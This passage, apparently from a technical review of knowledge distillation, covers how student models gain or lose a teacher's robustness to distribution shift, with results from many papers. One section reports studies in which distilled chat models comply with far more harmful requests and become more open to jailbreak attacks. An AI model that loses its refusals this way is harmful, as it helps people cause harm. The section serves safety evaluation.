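5. Train the student on the original and the new image together.

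Apart from the weights on each term, the loss is

CE(y, f(x)) + KL(g(x) ‖ f(x)) + KL(g(x′) ‖ f(x′)),

where x′ is the new image. The new image has no label term, because the original label may no longer fit it perfectly. Since the teacher doesn't change, developers can make the new images once and reuse them. Training costs about twice as much as usual, compared with 11 times for standard adversarial training, which keeps making new examples.

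On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, this method closed slightly more than half of the gap between the undistilled student and the teacher. Training on the new images without a teacher gave 51.7% accuracy on ImageNet-R, almost the same as plain distillation without the new images, while combining the two gave 65.1%. When Zhou and colleagues passed images through the VQGAN without the adversarial step, accuracy was only 49.3%.

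Plain distillation also raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 9 to 11 points for smaller students (a small transformer, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-34).

### Students inherit weaknesses too

CLIP does less well on artificially corrupted images. Its corruption error on ImageNet-C is 60.2, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. The ViT-B student, already trained with strong augmentation, scored 54.5 before distillation and 61.5 after plain distillation. A ResNet-50 student, which started out worse than CLIP at 76.7, improved to 69.0.

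Both students moved towards the teacher, which helped one and harmed the other. Zhou and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness to its training data, which contain mostly natural variation. This fits the earlier finding that a classifier built on CLIP's features lost much of its accuracy on slightly noisy images.

Discrete adversarial distillation avoided the harm, with a corruption error of 53.2. But a related method that uses the student's own adversarial examples and no teacher had a lower error of 44.7. Combining the two methods gave an error of 47.5 and reduced accuracy on ImageNet-R from 65.1% to 53.2%, so the student lost much of its gain from CLIP.

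A student can outscore its teacher. On Stylized-ImageNet, which gives photographs the textures of other images, the student trained with discrete adversarial distillation scored 22.4% and its teacher 18.5%. Even so, the city should test a teacher on the kind of shift it expects before distilling, because a model that is excellent with drawings may be poor with grainy night images.

### Do more elaborate methods help?

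Plain distillation compares only the final outputs. Other methods also compare the networks' internal features, or the relations between examples. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ShiftKD*, benchmarked more than 30 techniques, including methods of distillation, augmentation and data selection, on five datasets. PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet test new image styles, a diversity shift. Versions of CelebA and Colored MNIST test misleading features, a correlation shift. The teacher was a ResNet-50 and the student a ResNet-18:

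| Accuracy in the new setting | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | CelebA | Colored MNIST | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 82.6% | 70.7% | 38.8% | 84.7% | 11.9% | 57.8% |
| Student, ordinary training | 76.0% | 63.5% | 34.4% | 83.9% | 11.0% | 53.8% |
| Student, plain distillation | 81.1% | 65.4% | 37.5% | 84.6% | 12.9% | 56.3% |

None of the 15 more elaborate distillation methods beat plain distillation on average. Two matched it, and the worst averaged 50.4%, below ordinary training. Adding standard augmentation to plain distillation raised its average by at most one point.

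The negative result applies mainly to the elaborate methods, because plain distillation recovered more than half of the average difference between student and teacher. Distillation could not help much on Colored MNIST, because the teacher that the student imitates relies on the misleading colours itself and has an error of 88%.

More robust teachers made little difference. Training the teacher with invariant risk minimisation raised the student's accuracy from 10.3% to 11.4% on Colored MNIST and from 64.8% to 64.9% on OfficeHome. Zhang, Luo and colleagues caution that their negative findings depend on the setting. One important feature is that each teacher learned its task from the same training domains as its student. CLIP, by contrast, was trained on a far wider range of images than the students in the previous experiment, so they could learn more from it.

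### Distillation and spurious features

*Debiasing* methods are training methods that try to stop a model from relying on spurious features. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested whether distillation passes the benefit on to the student. They used eight debiasing methods and ordinary training on two language tasks and two image tasks, with teachers and students of five sizes.

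In one of the language tasks, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Models often learn to judge this by how many words the sentences share. For example, "The driver was seen by the pedestrian" and "The driver saw the pedestrian" share most of their words, but the second doesn't follow from the first. The HANS test set consists of examples where this shortcut is misleading.

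Cheng and colleagues define the *spurious gap* as a model's performance on ordinary test data minus its performance on such misleading data. Students were generally less accurate than their teachers on both kinds of data and relied more on spurious features. Large teachers and their students agreed more often on ordinary inputs than on misleading ones. The bound describes this situation, in which low disagreement on familiar inputs is falsely reassuring. The smallest students instead agreed with their teachers more often on the misleading inputs.

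The results are less discouraging when distilled students are compared with networks of the same size trained without a teacher. The students did better on ordinary data and about equally well on misleading data, so their spurious gap was wider only because they had improved on ordinary data. Students were also sometimes right where their teachers were wrong, so imperfect imitation sometimes helped.

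Teachers and students of similar size agreed more and had more similar spurious gaps. Under ordinary training, replacing a medium teacher with the next size up increased the smallest student's spurious gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

Cheng and colleagues then tried three remedies:

- Better data: train both models on data in which the spurious features are less predictive of the label.
- Gradual distillation: distil the teacher into a slightly smaller model, use that model as the next teacher, and continue down to the size required.
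- Teacher weights: start the student from some of the teacher's own layers, an approach that a later section examines.

| Average difference between teacher and student | Ordinary data | Misleading data | Spurious gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| With better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| With gradual distillation | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| With teacher weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

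The last column is hard to reconcile with the others. If all three averages cover the same models and tests, the difference in the spurious gap can't exceed the sum of the other two differences, but it does in every row. The remedies still rank in the same order on all three measures, with better data first. Better data also requires the most knowledge, because somebody has to know or detect which features are misleading.

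### Does the same happen in language models?

Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, report a similar pattern in language models, with a substantially larger gap between teacher and student on out-of-distribution data than on familiar data. They tried to reduce this gap by having another language model write five paraphrases of each training example. If the teacher's answers vary between the paraphrases, they probably depend on wording, so the student's loss gives that example less weight. The weight is proportional to exp(−D/τ), where D is the average disagreement between the teacher's answers and τ controls how sharply the weight falls as D grows.

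The table shows the results for a small DeBERTa model. MNLI and SQuAD are the training tasks, and the other columns are out-of-distribution tests. The question-answering scores measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Training method | MNLI | HANS | SQuAD | NewsQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 82.0 | 52.3 | 70.6 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
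| With paraphrases | 85.3 | 61.0 | 51.5 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| With paraphrases and weights | 84.7 | 61.5 | 51.4 | 55.1 | 52.1 |

Guessing would score about 50 on HANS, so the plainly distilled student had learned almost nothing that helped there. Most of the improvement came from the paraphrases. The weights added little for this model, perhaps because they were nearly equal (the effective sample size was at least 95% of the full set). They helped more with a Qwen model on HANS, where they added 2.2 points to the 1.1 gained from paraphrases. The paraphrases lowered this DeBERTa model's SQuAD score by 19 points, a large loss for a developer who also needs good performance on the original task.

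A student can also match its teacher's benchmark score while becoming less calibrated, less robust or less likely to refuse harmful requests. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls distillation a "lossy projection" because training matches only some of the teacher's behaviour on some inputs. Wang cites tests of distilled code models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% between students and teachers, which accuracy had not revealed. The paper recommends that developers report which abilities they measured, what the student lost and why the loss is acceptable.

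### Losing the refusal of harmful requests

Safety behaviour is a practical example. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, began with small chat models that already refused most harmful requests. They distilled larger chat models into them using about 15,000 harmless instructions, then measured how often the students complied with harmful requests. For each student, the table shows the safety test on which distillation did the most damage:

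| Student and test | Before | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain text | Ordinary fine-tuning, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% |

Training with the chat format's special markers, which show who is speaking, made the students follow instructions better but refuse less. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the drop in refusals mainly to the student's format, but in a further test on Llama and Gemma, the drop was small when only the teacher or only the student used the markers.

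Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did about as much damage to Gemma and Qwen, so imitating a teacher is not the only cause. The instructions in the data were harmless, so training on them did little to reinforce the students' refusals. Training updated only small matrices added to each student and left the original weights fixed. Training the whole network might have a different effect.

Distilling refusals can also make a student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three students on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The test also covered ten languages, six of them absent from the training prompts. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. After distillation, the rate of unsafe answers rose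 from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. The change for Llama-3-8B was not statistically significant.

About a third of the teacher's responses were borderline cases, such as careful discussions of a dangerous subject, rather than simple refusals. Removing them reduced or even reversed the harm. A small student may learn to discuss the subject without learning where to stop.

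Distillation can weaken a model's safety, but it doesn't always. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) examined models trained on the reasoning of a larger one. Some resisted attacks better afterwards and some barely changed, but the success rate of one kind of attack on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. The teacher's safety is therefore poor evidence about the student's, and developers need to test the student directly.

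### Why do students lose robustness?

One common explanation is the *capacity gap*, the idea that a small network can't represent everything a much larger teacher has learned. Cheng and colleagues' results on relative size support it, as does one result in ShiftKD. A stronger teacher scored 83.3% on PACS, compared with 82.6% for the usual teacher, but with plain distillation its student scored 78.8%, compared with 81.1% for the usual teacher's student.

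The teacher's size can't explain some other results. When Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 with plain distillation from CLIP, it scored 74.5% on ImageNet, compared with 66.5% for ordinary training. With discrete adversarial distillation from the same CLIP model, it scored only 63.6%. The small network may not have had enough capacity to learn from the additional altered images used in this method.

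Research on adversarial robustness, which is resistance to tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the input, raises similar doubts. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) found that a teacher with 73.7% accuracy under attack produced a student with 44.1%, while a teacher with 56.9% produced a student with 52.2%. Student robustness showed no consistent trend with teacher size. The less useful teachers were very confident on images that were difficult for the student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a teacher's confident answers on examples the student cannot learn robustly make the student memorise noise. Covariate shift is a different problem, so this evidence applies only by analogy.

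Students may also imitate their teachers poorly because training fails to find a good solution even though the network could represent one. On PACS, changing the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) from SGD to Adam reduced a distilled student's accuracy from 81.1% to 61.6%, with the same network and data. A badly chosen learning rate could have caused some of this drop, but that would also be a failure of training rather than of the network's capacity.

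The third explanation, data coverage, is that the student never sees how its teacher behaves on inputs like those in the target setting. This explanation has the strongest support. Discrete adversarial distillation kept the same teacher and student as plain distillation but added new images, and accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 13.6 points. Adding paraphrases had a similar effect in the language experiments.

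Each of Cheng and colleagues' remedies mainly addresses a different explanation, so their effects allow a rough comparison of the explanations. Better data reduced the difference in the spurious gap by 4.5 points, gradual distillation by 2.8 and teacher weights by 1.2. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the better data also changed the teacher's training.

The city can look for the cause by comparing the student with the teacher on its own frames. If they disagree even on daytime training frames, the likely problem is capacity or optimisation, and a larger student or better training may help. If they agree by day and disagree at night, the city can add unlabelled night frames to the distillation set, with the teacher's outputs as the targets. If they then disagree less on new night frames, and no more than before on daytime frames, the original student had enough capacity but its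 training data lacked the right inputs.

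## Which inputs should a student be taught on?

If students fall short of their teachers mainly because of missing inputs, the natural remedy is to add inputs. A teacher produces an output for any image, so the city needs no labels for the new images, which don't even have to show streets. Choosing the images is hard because there are far too many to try them all, and the teacher's outputs are more useful on some than on others.

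### Copying a cosine

Nix, Burg and Sinz (2023), in *HARD*, illustrate the problem with a single number as the input. The teacher is the function cos(x). The student is a small neural network that sees the teacher's output at a few values of x, too few to show that the cosine repeats. They compared four sets of training inputs and tested each student between −10 and 10:

| Training inputs | Between the original points | Beyond the original points |
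|---|---|---|
| Original points only | Student fails | Student fails |
| Mixup: (1 − α)x₁ + αx₂ | Student matches the teacher | Student fails |
| Fixed Gaussian noise: x + ε | Student matches the teacher | Student matches it within a fixed margin |
| Learned Gaussian noise | Student matches the teacher | Student matches it over a wider range |

Mixup can't extrapolate because a mixture of two numbers always lies between them. It interpolates well here because the teacher labels each mixed point, whereas ordinary mixup would average the two original labels. For example, the cosine is 1 at both 0 and 2π, so averaging would give 1 at π, where the true value is −1.

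With one input variable, a developer could widen the noise by hand. But an image has many thousands of pixels, and changing them at random rarely produces anything informative, so Nix and colleagues train a network to find useful changes.

### Searching for disagreement

Their method, HARD, adds an *augmentor*, a model that turns a training input x into a new input x′. With f for the student and g for the teacher as before, HARD uses two losses:

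L_student = D[f(x′), g(x′)],

L_teacher = D[g(x′), g(x)].

D is a distance between outputs, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence. L_student is large when the student disagrees with the teacher on the new input. L_teacher is large when the change has altered the teacher's own answer. The augmentor learns to maximise

λ_s · L_student − λ_t · L_teacher,

where λ_s and λ_t set the weight of each part, while the student learns to minimise L_student. The augmentor therefore looks for changes that the teacher ignores and the student doesn't. For the cosine, adding 2π to x is such a change: the teacher's output stays exactly the same, but a student that hasn't learned the repetition may be far off.

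Training alternates between the two:

1. Train the augmentor until the student's loss on the altered inputs rises above an upper threshold.
2. Save a copy of the augmentor, then train the student until its loss falls below a lower threshold.
3. Return to step 1.

During step 2, HARD picks a saved augmentor at random for each training batch so that the student can still handle earlier changes. Discrete adversarial distillation, described in the previous section, also makes new images, but it searches for changes that raise the teacher's loss, without using the student.

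### Shifted digits

Nix and colleagues first tested HARD on handwritten digits. The teacher was a ResNet-18, a convolutional network that applies the same filters at every position and so handles shifted digits well. The student was a small vision transformer, which does not have this property built in. Both trained on centred digits, and the augmentor could shift, rotate, scale or shear them.

| Model and training | Centred digits | Shifted digits |
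|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 99.5% | 92.8% |
| Student, no teacher | 98.3% | 40.4% |
| Student, plain distillation | 98.6% | 44.7% |
| Student, HARD | 99.2% | 84.1% |
| Student, no teacher, random shifts, rotations and scaling | 95.4% | 90.4% |
| Student, no teacher, the same shifts as the test set | 98.5% | 93.7% |

Plain distillation passed on almost none of the teacher's tolerance of shifts in digit position. HARD closed about four-fifths of the remaining gap without advance information that the test digits would be moved.

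The last two rows are controls, and both beat HARD on shifted digits. A developer who knows that digits will move would therefore do better to shift the training images than to run HARD's search. The search was also made easier because the researchers limited the augmentor to a family of changes that included the right one. With a simpler student, a multilayer perceptron, HARD raised accuracy on shifted digits from 40.3% to 68.9%, while an earlier method designed to transfer such symmetries reached 95.2%.

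Plain distillation sometimes passes on an invariance. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) trained students only on central crops of images, using teachers trained on random crops. Some students became more consistent across random crops, but those trained to match the teacher's internal features did not.

### Natural images

On CIFAR-10, a transformer distilled from a ResNet-18 teacher reached 87.8% accuracy with HARD's spatial changes, compared with 80.9% with standard augmentation. The teacher scored 92.5%. These scores are on ordinary test images, so the gain shows better learning from a small dataset, not robustness to a shift.

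The ImageNet experiments did test shifts. The teacher was a ResNet-50 trained to resist corruption, and one of the students was a small vision transformer. The comparison was demanding, because plain distillation already used AugMix, mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one image onto another. Besides the spatial augmentor, the researchers tried one that learns how to combine images and one that redraws them with a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator. Lower is better in the last column:

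| Model and training | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 46.8% | 32.6% | 53.0 |
| Student, no teacher | 26.3% | 13.8% | 78.1 |
| Plain distillation with strong augmentation | 45.0% | 29.6% | 56.8 |
| HARD, spatial changes | 40.8% | 26.2% | 62.2 |
| HARD, learned mixing | 45.4% | 29.9% | 56.2 |
| HARD, redrawn images | 45.4% | 30.7% | 57.4 |

Random augmentation had already brought the student close to its teacher, and the learned augmentors added about one point at best. The spatial augmentor, which was very useful for digits, made the student worse on all three sets. A search for disagreement can find only the changes its augmentor can make. Sketches and corrupted photographs differ from ordinary photographs in style and texture, and moving the image does not imitate those differences.

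### Groups missing from the training data

Popp, Laube and colleagues apply the same idea to missing combinations, such as the pedestrians in daylight that were absent from the crossing example. Their paper, *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025), uses three small training sets with whole groups removed:

- CelebA-HQ: the task is to label a celebrity's face as male or female. The only women in the training set are young and blond, and the only men are old and not blond.
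- SpuCo Birds: the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Every waterbird in training is over water and every landbird is over land.
- BAR: the task is to recognise six sports. The test photographs come from places that do not appear in training.

They distilled a large CLIP model into a small transformer on these images, then looked at where the two disagreed in testing. On CelebA-HQ, 2,256 of 2,351 disagreements (96%) were on groups absent from training, as were 779 of 828 (94%) on SpuCo Birds. Absent groups make up half of the SpuCo Birds test set, so disagreement was about 16 times as common on them as on the groups seen in training. Teacher–student disagreement can therefore help find groups that nobody has noticed are missing from the training data, provided the teacher is reliable on those groups.

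Their method, ConfiG, makes images in those gaps with a diffusion model:

1. Distil an auxiliary student on the real images, so that it picks up their spurious features.
2. Take a real image, choose a different class at random as the target y, and edit the image towards that class.
3. Adjust the diffusion model's starting noise and text conditioning to lower f_y² + (1 − g_y)², where f_y and g_y are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to y.
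4. Distil a new student on the real images, replacing each with a generated one half the time.

The objective is small only when the teacher is confident in the target class and the student is not. Suppose the target is "female". If the teacher gives it a probability of 0.95 and the student 0.90, the objective is about 0.81. If darker hair lowers the student's probability to 0.10 and leaves the teacher's unchanged, the objective falls to about 0.01. An edit that turned the face into a man's could lower both probabilities to 0.05, but the objective would be about 0.9. The teacher's term therefore penalizes edits that lower the student's probability by changing the correct answer.

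### Results on the worst group

Popp and colleagues compared ConfiG with six other methods that augment images with diffusion models. All the students learned from the same teacher, and the other methods generated 8 to 28 images for every ConfiG image to equalise compute. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model performs worst.

| Training images | CelebA-HQ, worst group | SpuCo Birds, worst group | BAR, overall |
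|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 53.4% | 13.0% | 37.7% |
| Six rival methods (range) | 65.0–75.7% | 22.9–32.1% | 45.9–59.3% |
| Editing between classes only | 87.0% | 33.2% | 44.1% |
| Search for disagreement only | 71.1% | 21.6% | 39.4% |
| ConfiG (both) | 88.2% | 39.5% | 58.7% |
| Teacher | 91.9% | 93.8% | 95.7% |

On CelebA-HQ, nearly all of the gain came from editing between classes. This makes sense because turning an old, dark-haired man into an old, dark-haired woman creates one of the missing groups. The search for disagreement added only 1.2 points there, but 6.3 on SpuCo Birds and 14.6 on BAR.

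The student was still far behind its teacher on the last two datasets. It scored 39.5% on the worst group of birds, below the 50% that guessing would give. Stronger crops, flips and mixup, which take less compute, also did well. A student trained with them on real images alone reached 37.2% on the worst group of birds and 61.7% on BAR. Adding ConfiG raised these scores to 51.6% and 68.8%, so the two approaches are best used together.

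The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, suitable augmentation narrows the gap between training and test loss. But the proof holds the student fixed, so the gap narrows because harder training images raise the training loss while the test loss stays the same. The evidence that the method improves the student therefore comes from the experiments.

### Teaching on unrelated images

HARD and ConfiG both start from images of the task, but a student can also learn from unrelated images. *Knowledge distillation using unlabeled mismatched images* (2017), an early example, distilled a classifier of handwritten digits using small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Students learned better from more complex images.

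In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) taught students using only a single picture. They cut a large photograph of a busy city street into many small patches, then rotated, sheared, recoloured and mixed them. The teacher, a ResNet-18, scored 69.5% on ImageNet. A larger student, a double-width ResNet-50, started from random weights, trained only on these patches and reached 69.0%. A standard-width ResNet-50 student reached 66.2%.

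The patches have no correct labels, but the method doesn't need any because its loss is only KL(g(x) ‖ f(x)). A teacher that classifies 1,000 kinds of object must divide its probability among them even when the image is a patch of brick wall. That division doesn't describe the wall, but it depends on the edges, colours and textures that the teacher responds to. A student that reproduces many such divisions probably has to compute similar features. *Knowledge distillation* (2021) calls this approach function matching, and recommends showing both networks exactly the same heavily altered image and training for a very long time.

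Asano and Saeed's other experiments fit this explanation:

- When the student saw only the teacher's top class for each patch, and not the full set of probabilities, the larger student's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 43.8%.
- Patches of random noise taught nothing. Accuracy stayed at 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes.
- After 30 passes through the data, a sparser photograph of a bridge gave 40.0%, compared with 52.2% for the city.
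- A more accurate teacher was worse. With the same ResNet-50 student, a ResNet-50 teacher led to 55.5% and the ResNet-18 to 66.2%.

The test images came from the teacher's training distribution, which was far from the student's training inputs. The student therefore learned to match its teacher under a large covariate shift, but the experiment does not show that the student would stay accurate on inputs where the teacher is inaccurate.

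### Moving images towards the teacher's domain

Accuracy falls as the available images become less like the ones the teacher knows. Fang, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Mosaicking to Distill*, distilled teachers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using images from other datasets. From ImageNet and from Places365, a collection of scenes, they kept only images on which the teacher was unsure, so as to leave out pictures of CIFAR-100 objects. The figures are averages over five pairs of networks:

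| Images used for distillation | Plain distillation | MosaicKD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 72.3% | |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet subset | 43.3% | 67.6% |
| Places365 subset | 38.2% | 66.2% |
| House numbers | 26.6% | 41.4% |

Even house numbers taught the students far more than the 1% that guessing would give. MosaicKD, their own method, does better by building new images out of familiar parts. Different animals can have similar fur, so a picture of one may contain patches that would suit another. A generator learns to make whole images that satisfy three requirements:

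- Each small patch should look like a patch from the available images.
- The teacher should confidently assign the whole image to one of its classes.
- The student should disagree with the teacher.

The best patch size depends on how unrelated the available images are to the task. On 32-pixel images, patches of 8 to 18 pixels worked best with CIFAR-10, but patches of 4 to 8 pixels were better with house numbers, which share only small details with photographs of objects. Fine distinctions remained difficult. In a task of identifying 200 bird species with only scene images available, MosaicKD raised accuracy from 11.1% to 26.1%, while a student trained on real bird photographs reached 41.4%.

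*AuG-KD* (2024) addresses a situation closer to the city's, in which the student will work in a different domain from its teacher's. It moves the student's images towards the teacher's domain, guided by the teacher's uncertainty, and then blends the results with the originals. This gives the teacher inputs it can handle while still exposing the student to its own domain.

### When the teacher is wrong

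All these methods treat the teacher's answer as correct, which is riskier when the student is trained on inputs where the two disagree. Suppose the city runs its teacher and student on 1,000 night frames. The teacher is wrong about whether a pedestrian is present on 50 frames and the student on 100, including 20 where both are wrong. They disagree on 110 frames, 30 where the teacher is wrong and 80 where the student is. The teacher is therefore wrong on 5% of all frames but 27% of the disagreements, so a person should check a sample of its answers before the city trains the student on them.

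HARD and ConfiG have safeguards, but neither guarantees a correct answer. HARD favors changes that don't alter the teacher's output, but this safeguard fails if the teacher ignores something important. ConfiG requires the teacher to be confident, and models can be confidently wrong. When Popp and colleagues used a weaker CLIP teacher on CelebA-HQ, ConfiG still helped, but the student's average accuracy across groups fell from 95.7% to 90.2%.

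In the bird experiment, the teacher, CLIP, relied on class names, and "waterbird" and "landbird" contain the names of the misleading backgrounds. CLIP performed poorly with these names, so the researchers gave it species names instead and grouped the answers. With the original names, it could easily have passed on the association that ConfiG was meant to remove.

Fang, Bao and colleagues had a similar problem with unrelated images. They tried to balance the classes by showing the student more of the images that the teacher had assigned to classes it rarely predicted. Accuracy fell from 62.7% to 59.4% with CIFAR-10 images and from 38.2% to 28.1% with scenes. Most of the images belonged to none of the teacher's classes, so the balancing mainly repeated the teacher's mistakes.

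Students may even pick up a teacher's errors more readily than its correct answers. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), incorrect patterns transferred more than correct ones, and teachers that fitted their training labels less well influenced their students more. On images of house numbers, a random control gave better test accuracy than any real distillation, so some of the benefit of distillation may have little to do with what the teacher has learned.

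### Teachers shown mixed images

Mixup is a common way to give a student more inputs, but a blend of two photographs is unlike anything that most teachers have seen. Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, measured how teachers respond to such blends. For a mixture x′ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, where λ is now the share of the first image, they calculated the average of

KL(λg(x₁) + (1 − λ)g(x₂) ‖ g(x′)).

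This is zero if the teacher's answer to the blend is the same blend of its answers to the originals. It was largest for even blends, at 3.1 to 4.7 for four teachers on CIFAR-100. Medina and colleagues then divided it by the entropy of the teacher's answer, which measures how spread out the answer's probabilities are. Near even blends, the ratio was above 1 for two large teachers, ConvNeXt-Large and ResNet152V2. They conclude that the teacher's signal for such blends is dominated by unfamiliarity with the input rather than useful information about the classes.

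The ratio can overstate the problem. If a teacher shown an even blend of a cat image and a dog image gives "cat" 0.999 and "dog" 0.001, the divergence is about 2.8 and the entropy only 0.008, so the ratio is very large. But "cat" is not an absurd answer. A high ratio can mean either that the teacher's answer was arbitrary or that it picked one of the two objects in the image.

The blends still improved the students' accuracy. With ConvNeXt-Large as the teacher, a small MobileNet student reached 82.8% on CIFAR-100 after plain distillation and 86.3% with mixup. With the other three teachers, mixup raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.1 points. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, improved with three of the four teachers and worsened slightly with ConvNeXt-Tiny.

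The students stayed close to their teachers on real images but differed much more on blends, where their responses were smoother than the teachers' odd answers. The students had no labels in this experiment, so the smoothness probably reflects what is easy for a small network to fit. A student that can't reproduce every irregularity in its teacher's answers may average some of them out.

The gains under corruption depended on the type. The table compares the ConvNeXt-Large student with one trained without a teacher, at the highest severity:

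| Corruption | No teacher | Distillation with mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 26.9% | 65.9% |
| Fog | 46.9% | 64.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 6.1% | 9.3% |
| Pixelation | 19.5% | 18.1% |

The comparison doesn't include distillation without mixup, so it can't separate the effect of the blends from the effect of the teacher. Medina and colleagues suggest that blending helps with smooth changes such as fog because a blend is itself a smooth change. Pixelation replaces small regions with blocks of uniform colour, and under heavy pixelation the students of all four teachers did worse than the student trained without a teacher.

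## Can robustness be kept or moved through a model's weights?

If the city buys a more powerful camera, it may be able to run a large pretrained model directly instead of distilling it. It would probably still fine-tune the model on its own daytime photographs. Fine-tuning usually improves accuracy on similar photographs, but it can make the model less accurate at night.

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned all the weights of a large CLIP model on ImageNet. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, while its average accuracy on five shifted test sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. In this section, the source distribution is the one the fine-tuning data came from.

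### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains the loss of robustness by dividing a network into two parts. The lower layers turn an input into features, and the last layer turns the features into an answer. Fine-tuning usually starts with random or zero weights in the last layer, so the network's first answers are wrong. Correcting them changes both the last layer and the features, but the features change mainly for inputs like those in the fine-tuning data. The last layer then fits these changed features and is less suited to the features of other inputs.

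Suppose an input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The model is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where v is the last layer. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂, so b₁ and b₂ are both 1 and v only has to become 2. x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning example.

- If only v is trainable, it reaches 2 and the model is correct for every input.
- If all three numbers are trainable and v starts at zero, b₂ stays at 1, because x₂ is always zero and gives no signal to change it. The other two grow together until their product is 2, with v at about 1.25 and b₁ at about 1.60. The model now fits the fine-tuning data perfectly but multiplies x₂ by 1.25 instead of 2.

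Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. With perfect pretrained features, training only the last layer gives no error on shifted inputs, while full fine-tuning from a random last layer has some error throughout training, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem. Even when they used target data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy on the target sets, versus 67.1% for training only the last layer.

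Their remedy is to train the last layer first and then fine-tune everything. In the example, the second stage would start with v = 2 and no error to correct, so the features would not move. The table gives average accuracy across six training datasets and ten shifted test sets:

| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
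| Last layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning beat last-layer training on only two of the ten target sets, ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, both attempts to reproduce the original data. It can also do better when the pretrained features are poor, because freezing them then preserves little that is useful.

The theory describes real networks only roughly. It implies that features in unseen directions do not move, but on a dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images almost as far as those of source images (0.0167 and 0.0188). As the theory predicts, training the last layer first reduced both movements, to about 0.001.

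### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

Wortsman and colleagues let fine-tuning change the features, then undo part of the change. Their method, WiSE-FT, takes the original weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁ and computes

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where the mixing weight α is between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning moved one weight from 0.20 to 0.26, an α of 0.5 sets it to 0.23. The result is a single model of the usual size, so it runs as fast as before. These are the results for the large CLIP model:

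| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 73.4% | 77.7% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 70.5% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% | 65.4% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% | 79.9% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 79.5% | 71.1% |

The averaged model beat the two models it was made from on all six test sets, including ImageNet. A developer can average weights this way after almost any kind of fine-tuning, or use the averaged model as a teacher, as *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) does.

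### Why can a straight line between two models work?

Averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights typically produces a network no more accurate than an untrained one. One reason is that the same feature can end up in different units of the two networks, so the average mixes weights for unrelated features.

Earlier experiments, reviewed by Wortsman and colleagues, found that error often stays low along the straight line between the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. WiSE-FT uses the line between the pretrained model's weights and those of its fine-tuned version.

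If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the model's output scores change almost in proportion to the change in weights, so averaging two models' weights gives roughly the same result as averaging their scores. The results are identical when only the last layer has changed.

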